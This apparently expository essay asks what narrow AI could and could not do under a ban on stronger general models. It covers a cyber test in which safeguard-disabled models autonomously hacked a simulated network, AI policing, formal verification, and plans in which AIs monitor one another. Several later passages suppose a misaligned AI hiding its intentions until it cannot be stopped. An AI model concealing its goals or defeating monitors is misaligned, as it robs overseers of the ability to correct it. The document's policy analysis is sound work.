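In hacking, the greatest new danger comes from general AI. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Researchers reviewed the network's design for security and did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

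EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate in this test were below about 78%. The rate against a real company could be much lower. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test shows that the models can find and carry out a difficult attack, but not that a member of the public could use them to do it.

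Both Astra models are general-purpose. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Moonshot's experience also suggests this. A ban on stronger general models would therefore limit new hacking ability more than it would limit biological design tools, but attackers could keep using models they had already downloaded.

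### Rules for what remains

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre accepts that the tools he would permit carry serious risks. He says "a clear...maybe" on whether people can manage those risks. The table shows what a ban on new, stronger general models would leave in place, and some rules that could help.

| Danger | What would remain | Rules that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Existing general-purpose agents | Limits on what agents may do alone |
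| Biological misuse | Most specialised design tools | DNA screening; controlled access to the riskiest tools and data |
| Hacking | Existing models and ordinary attack software | Security standards and liability for unsafe software |
| Military targeting | Most classifiers and autonomous weapons | Weapons treaties; standards for human review |
| Surveillance | Face recognition and tracking | Privacy law, warrants and independent courts |
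| Manipulation | Addictive feeds and convincing fake people | Bans on impersonation; a duty for AI assistants to serve their users |

Aguirre proposes the last two rules. He also wants strong restrictions on publishing powerful models, since people can usually remove the safety measures once they have the weights. These restrictions are hard to apply to narrow AI because scientists rely on open biological tools. They could also concentrate power in the companies allowed to keep the models. He suggests public or nonprofit ownership as a partial remedy, but citizens may fear a government that owns a face recognition system.

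### Proving that software and chips work

Narrow AI could also strengthen a ban. One promising use is formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program has a certain property. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all.

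Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took researchers about 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce the labor such proofs take. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a simple program can check its proofs, so a government could use a prover made by a company it distrusted.

Chip makers have used formal verification for decades. After a division error in Intel's Pentium chip cost the company $475 million in 1994, the industry became much keener on proving its circuits correct. The security features that would enforce a limit on computation are good candidates for formal verification because they can be small and have a clear purpose.

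Aguirre's "Apollo project" would fund this work, including developing ways to prove that an AI system has a working off switch and using AI to rewrite existing software so that people can verify it.

A proof covers only what someone has stated precisely. It could show that pressing a button cuts the power, but not that an AI would never persuade the operator not to press it. Nobody has a formal definition of "does not harm people". General-purpose agents are also better than specialised provers at verifying programs, so a ban that removed them would slow verification.

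### Defences against disease and cyberattacks

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a 2025 RAND report that found biology favours attackers over defenders. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and medical countermeasures. Narrow systems suit much of this work. One could look for unusual patterns in wastewater samples, and another could help design an antibody.

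Computer defence depends more on general AI. If a ban took the best models away from law-abiding companies and hospitals, criminals could still use downloaded copies. Defenders would have to rely on scanners and other specialised programs against a more flexible attacker. Verified software would reduce this disadvantage because it has fewer flaws for an attacker to exploit, however good their model is.

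Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a broader plan, which he calls defensive acceleration. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he urges people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filtration, vaccines and secure hardware. Many of these need no AI, and he applies the same test whether a technology is narrow or general.

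The result of this test is clear for an air filter but not for a protein model, which might help one person design a vaccine and another design a toxin. The developer could still favour defence by choosing who gets access and which data to include. Buterin's approach can therefore help governments choose which narrow AI to fund, but it isn't precise enough for deciding what to prohibit.

In January 2025, Buterin suggested that if defence and liability were not enough, large AI chips should need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running. By withholding signatures, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. A signature would work for every chip or none, so nobody could shut down a rival and carry on alone. But this would also rule out exemptions for large narrow projects, so a drug company's chips would stop along with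 OpenAI's.

### Turchin's AI police

Monitoring is the most troubling use of narrow AI under a ban. Inspectors could use classifiers only to check what chips are doing, but Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, considers much broader monitoring. He builds on AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea of an "AI Nanny" that would watch over the world and prevent anyone from creating a more dangerous AI. Goertzel's Nanny would be superintelligent, so people would have to solve the problem it was meant to postpone before they could build it.

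Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes avoiding this with narrow AI. A country or group would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overrule everyone else. It would then use AI to detect and stop attempts to build superintelligence, as well as other global threats.

In the abstract, Turchin calls the result "a global surveillance state powered by a Narrow AI" and says that a similar but more limited system already exists in China. The people running such a state could look for political opponents as easily as illegal AI research, and the advantage that put them in charge would make them very hard to remove. Other countries would have a strong reason to race for that advantage, or to attack a country that was about to get it.

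Someone who considers human extinction likely might accept even this. But while dangerous AI requires thousands of chips, governments can watch data centres instead of people, which is much less intrusive. If training ever took so little computing power that a home computer could do it, inspectors would have to look inside homes. Preventing algorithms from improving is therefore partly a way to avoid needing anything like Turchin's police.

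### Who would do the alignment research

Few supporters of a pause want to rely on monitoring forever, but they disagree about how it should end. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would use general AI to solve the alignment problem. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers should first train several AIs independently and have them monitor one another, while other teams try to defeat these controls. Developers would then use better training and tools for examining a model's internal workings to try to make AIs that are as capable as top human experts and honest enough to help. Vast numbers of these AIs would research how to make stronger AI safe.

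Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish the job alone in ten years. A billion honest AIs working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. In theory, they would do as much work in a year as 100 billion people. If they failed, Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

He puts the chance of catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15% but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also warns that an intelligent, misaligned AI might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

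Concealment is a large part of MIRI's objection. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that limited AIs might help researchers understand what goes on inside other models, but they object to asking AI to solve the whole problem. They argue that an AI capable of doing that would already be dangerous, and that people would not know enough to tell a correct solution from a persuasive mistake.

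A billion AI researchers are only useful if somebody can check their work. A proof in Lean is easy to check, but it is hard to check an argument that an AI's goals will remain harmless as it becomes more intelligent. The AIs could check one another, though this would fail if similar training had given them the same faults. Kokotajlo thinks people can probably solve alignment if they carry out Plan A very well. The plan depends on the honesty of the AI researchers, and MIRI would rather not build them.

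Under Plan A, general AI would do most of the research, while narrow AI could help verify chips and detect cheating. Under MIRI's stricter halt, human researchers would have to do that research with specialised tools, which are poorly suited to a problem whose parts nobody can fully list. Kokotajlo estimates that the research would probably take more than a decade this way.

### Making people more intelligent

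Yudkowsky and some others at MIRI favour using a halt in AI development to enhance human intelligence. More capable people might solve alignment, or at least understand the problem well enough to know when they hadn't solved it.

One possible method is embryo selection. Parents using IVF would have several embryos tested, and a statistical model would predict from their genes which was likely to score highest on intelligence tests. The expected gain over choosing at random is roughly:

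gain = e × r × s

Here e depends on the number of embryos and is about 1.54 for ten. The correlation r measures how well the model predicts the genetic differences between siblings, and s is the size of those differences. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used 7.5 IQ points for s in a 2014 paper. With a perfect model (r = 1), choosing among ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points. If r were 0.3, the gain would be about 3.5 points.

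Narrow AI could help by raising r, but it would need genetic data and test results from many people. The model could be small. Fitting a simple one to a million people's genomes at a million positions, with a thousand passes through the data, takes around 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is millions of times less than the draft treaty allows without approval. MIRI can therefore support this work without exempting the increasingly capable medical AI it worries about.

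Gains of this size would not turn an average child into a great scientist. Larger gains would require repeated selection or extensive gene editing, and nobody has shown that these are safe in people. The predictions are also less accurate for groups that supplied little of the data, so the benefits would be unequal. Many people object to any selection of children for intelligence, partly because of the history of eugenics. Greater intelligence also might not make people more cautious about building AI.

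The method is also slow. A child selected as an embryo in 2028 might start serious research around 2055. If narrow AI kept algorithms improving at a third of the usual pace until then, the computation needed for a given capability would fall almost 20,000-fold. Governments that wanted to wait for these researchers would have to restrict narrow AI research as well, or keep lowering the limits on training.
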